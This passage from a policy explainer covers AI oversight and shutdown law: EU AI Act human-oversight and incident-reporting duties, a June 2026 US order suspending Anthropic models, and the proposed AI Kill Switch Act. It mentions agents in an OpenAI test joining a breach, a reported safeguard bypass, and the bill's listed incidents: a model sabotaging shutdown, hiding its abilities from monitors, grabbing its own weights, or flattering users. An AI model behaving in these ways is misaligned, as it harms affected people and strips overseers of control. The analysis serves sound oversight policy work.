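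An executive who can halt a model has limited attention and will probably start skimming if sent all 40 reports. That is a strong reason not to send every report to the top, but it does little to justify collecting fewer. A company can set a low threshold for recording a warning and a higher one for interrupting a senior person. A reviewer reads the new reports, groups those with a similar cause and escalates a group when it grows.

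At OpenAI, such a reviewer could have linked the May sighting of the message board to the June alert, which would have given the on-call staff a much better reason to stop the run.

Grouping reports takes time, so it suits harms that build up slowly. The first report of a customer data leak or an agent with stolen credentials should reach the person on call, even if most such reports turn out to be false, because the harm from missing a real one may be impossible to repair.

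The company can check its threshold by having a second person reread a random sample of the reports the reviewer didn't pass on. If two out of 50 should have gone to someone senior, the same is probably true of roughly 80 of the year's 2,080 extra reports. The reviewer would then need either a lower threshold or better guidance on what to look for.

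## What does the law require, and who can order a shutdown?

An escalation procedure can give an engineer the authority to pause a model, but the company wrote the procedure and can change it. Laws can require developers to build systems that people can oversee, require companies to report incidents, or let officials order a shutdown. As of early December 2026, the EU's oversight duties are a year from taking effect, while some reporting duties already apply. The United States has no law written for shutting down an AI model, but in June its government got two models switched off by other means.

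### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, policing and the courts, and Annex I covers products in which AI may serve as a safety component. Annex III also includes emergency triage tools like the one in the two imagined hospitals. A shop's refund agent or a coding agent with access to a live database would usually be in neither annex, so Article 14 would not apply to most of the agents in the recorded incidents.

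The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with this year's amendments, requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
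- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

This requires much more than an off switch. If a triage tool displays only its final rankings, the provider would struggle to show that nurses can monitor it for faults. The words "in a safe state" also matter, because an abrupt stop can cause harm.

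Article 14 sets no limit on how long a stop may take or how soon an overseer should be able to spot a fault, so a stop procedure that takes an hour might comply. It includes no equivalent of the time margin that experts recommended for nuclear plant crews.

The Act also leaves staffing mostly open. It sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the organisation can still decide how many systems each overseer watches.

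Article 14 also does not name a test that would prove oversight works, such as adding known errors and counting how many the staff catch. The clause on over-reliance looks especially weak, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent over-reliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

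Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in Annex I products. On 24 July 2026, the EU published the AI Omnibus, which amends the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and guidance. If those standards include response times or tests of overseers, they could fill much of the gap.

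The Omnibus also softened a more general duty on training. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to help staff develop that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### How soon companies must report

The table compares four sets of reporting deadlines. The European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems. The EU's code of practice is voluntary and covers the most capable general-purpose models. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover developers of the most advanced models.

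| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Published July 2025; binds only companies that sign |
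| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | – | From 1 January 2027 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and the AI Act became generally applicable in August 2026. But the article's reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers therefore seem to have little to report under it before then.

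The deadlines start only when a company knows about the incident, so none of them limits detection time. They are also too long to limit most harm windows. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted just under 58 hours, so a company that noticed the first leak at once could have met a 72-hour deadline after the attack was over. The agent that makes 100 wrong changes a minute to a customer database would make 144,000 in 24 hours, the shortest deadline in the table.

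Reporting an incident doesn't by itself stop the system, either. Article 73 gives the national authority seven days after receiving the report to take measures, which under EU product law can include withdrawing or recalling the system. If a company takes all 15 days it has to report, the authority might not act until 22 days after the company learned of the problem.

Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and ensuring accountability among the aims of Article 73. An authority that hears from several companies, such as the ten pharmacy chains in the earlier example, may notice a common cause and warn others that have not yet had the problem. Article 73 helps by allowing an incomplete first report.

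To protect evidence, Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause before it has told the authorities. The provider may still stop the system immediately. A company that wants to try repairs the same night should first save an untouched copy and send the authorities a short report.

A deadline might also speed up decisions inside a company during a slow incident, because somebody with authority has to decide whether to report it. If a 15-day deadline had started when OpenAI first saw the message board, around 26 May, the company would have had to decide by 10 June, a month before the breach.

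But the existing rules probably would not have required a report in May. Article 73 covers incidents that have already done serious harm. SB 53 was in force, and it covers certain kinds of deception by a model, but it covers loss of control only when somebody dies or is injured. Reporting near misses is largely voluntary, even though other companies could learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

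Companies may also disagree about which harms are serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies the difficulty of applying that threshold consistently as a key problem. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025 but had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in mid-2026. By then, only a few member states had given the Commission the contact points for their authorities.

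In the United States, the state deadlines depend partly on Congress. The original version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, outlined a version in November that would leave stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

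### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, the letter ordered it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a legal analysis written three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the practical effect "a global kill switch" because Anthropic cut off all its users, including Americans.

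Rozenshtein writes that access ended within hours. The Monexus, a minor news site, reports that the department had allowed 90 minutes (*Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After US Export-Control Order*, 2026).

The government did not publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which control sensitive technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

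Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but uncertain, depending on what exactly the department meant to control:

- It could control the models' weights, which are the clearest case of technology. But customers never receive the weights, since the models run on Anthropic's servers, so this would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.
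- It could control dangerous outputs, such as help with cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs.
- It could control any use of the running model. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access.

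Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise calls the use of export law unprecedented.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

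If Anthropic was right, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another company's model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If Sacks was right, the order may have removed a serious danger, though the government would still have taken longer to decide than Anthropic took to comply.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Undoing the shutdown took 18 days. The shutdown itself had taken hours because Anthropic cooperated and ran every copy itself.

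### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a power designed for this purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others as a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

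Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days, and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Responders use similar steps to contain an agent.

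The Secretary could order a stop or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these events would qualify, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
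- The model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Three of these don't require deaths or financial losses, so the government could in principle step in early. The last is so broad that, read literally, it might cover the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Any order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

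The Secretary would issue the order through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The government's decision time would therefore add to the company's. Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident, so the department might not hear of it until long after it ended. The bill sets no time limit for the stop itself. A company under an order would have to save the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review.

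Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the fine could be nearly 15 times what it earns by keeping the model running.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during a test, which the bill excludes if it is structured, and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, especially as the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. It would be stronger if the exclusion ended when a model affects anyone outside the test.

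A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

The longer a mistaken shutdown takes to reverse, the surer the government should be before ordering one. Suppose that a shutdown costs a model's users $5 million a day, and that an immediate stop prevents $100 million in harm if the alarm is right. If officials can reverse a mistaken order after one day, the order is justified under the break-even rule for automatic stops when the chance that the alarm is right is above about 5%. That threshold rises to 26% if reversal takes the full seven days, and to 47% if it takes 18 days, as in June. A faster appeal would protect companies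 and let the government act on weaker evidence.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January. After that, a member would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. That may help, but the bill would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

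### Other ways to order a stop

The FRONTIER Act would reach further inside companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". That could include an unreleased model that a company is testing internally. But the Secretary would have to recognise the danger in advance, which OpenAI did not do in May or June even though its staff had seen the agents misbehave.

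Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended duty could extend to search engines and software that checks prescriptions. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could mean more delay. Paul's concern about scope seems reasonable, but cost and revenue thresholds like those in the House bill would address most of it.

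In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Several other MPs supported it, as did the head of the campaign group Control AI, who argued that a country unable to shut off a dangerous model is not fully sovereign.

The EU already has a power of this kind, although it comes from product regulation and is not designed for emergencies. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

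### Objections to government shutdown powers

A switch that can disable a widely used model would be an attractive target for attackers, but the House bill would not create a central one. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers and that each company would carry out the order itself. An attacker could still target one company's shutdown mechanism or forge an order, so companies would need a dependable way to check that an order is genuine. Because the companies would control the switches, the government would have to rely on their cooperation, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes.

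A shutdown also interrupts everything that depends on the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work could break down overnight and that a switch triggered too readily could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed, because they have less money to spread across several models.

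The bill addresses this problem through its graduated response and the duty to warn users. It also requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. These measures only partly solve the problem, because milder measures may be considered but not used, and a warning may arrive at the same moment as the cut-off. A business that depends on one model would need its own fallback whether or not the bill passes, since a technical fault could make the model unavailable just as suddenly.

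In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use a kill switch law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer.

His point about speed is convincing for fast incidents. OpenAI took five and a half hours to act on an alert from its own network in July, and a department that depends on the company for information could hardly have acted faster. The power makes more sense against an incident that lasts for weeks, or a company that refuses to act. The risk of a false baseline is harder to judge, because it depends on whether companies would do more without the law.

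No law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down, according to a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Requiring developers to maintain that ability could shorten the time it takes to stop a system even if the government never ordered a shutdown, because the company's own staff would use the same mechanism. DW reports that Lieu also wants the federal government to have clear authority and a clear process to shut down a model that goes rogue.

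The June order shows how such a power could go wrong. Rozenshtein describes it as "standardless" and based on disputed facts, and concludes that Congress should set clear standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The House bill requires a report to Congress on each order and allows a court to review the order. But the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, which is weak protection for a company that the government already dislikes.

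Downloaded models remain the largest gap. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that all of it would have to be found before it could be shut down. A developer that publishes weights but doesn't host the model for others appears to fall outside the House bill. The Secretary could widen the definitions, but no order to a developer can recall copies that other people already have. A government would have to act against the machines running those copies. Sobel's amendment would have allowed this for data centres, though switching off a data centre also stops every other service there.
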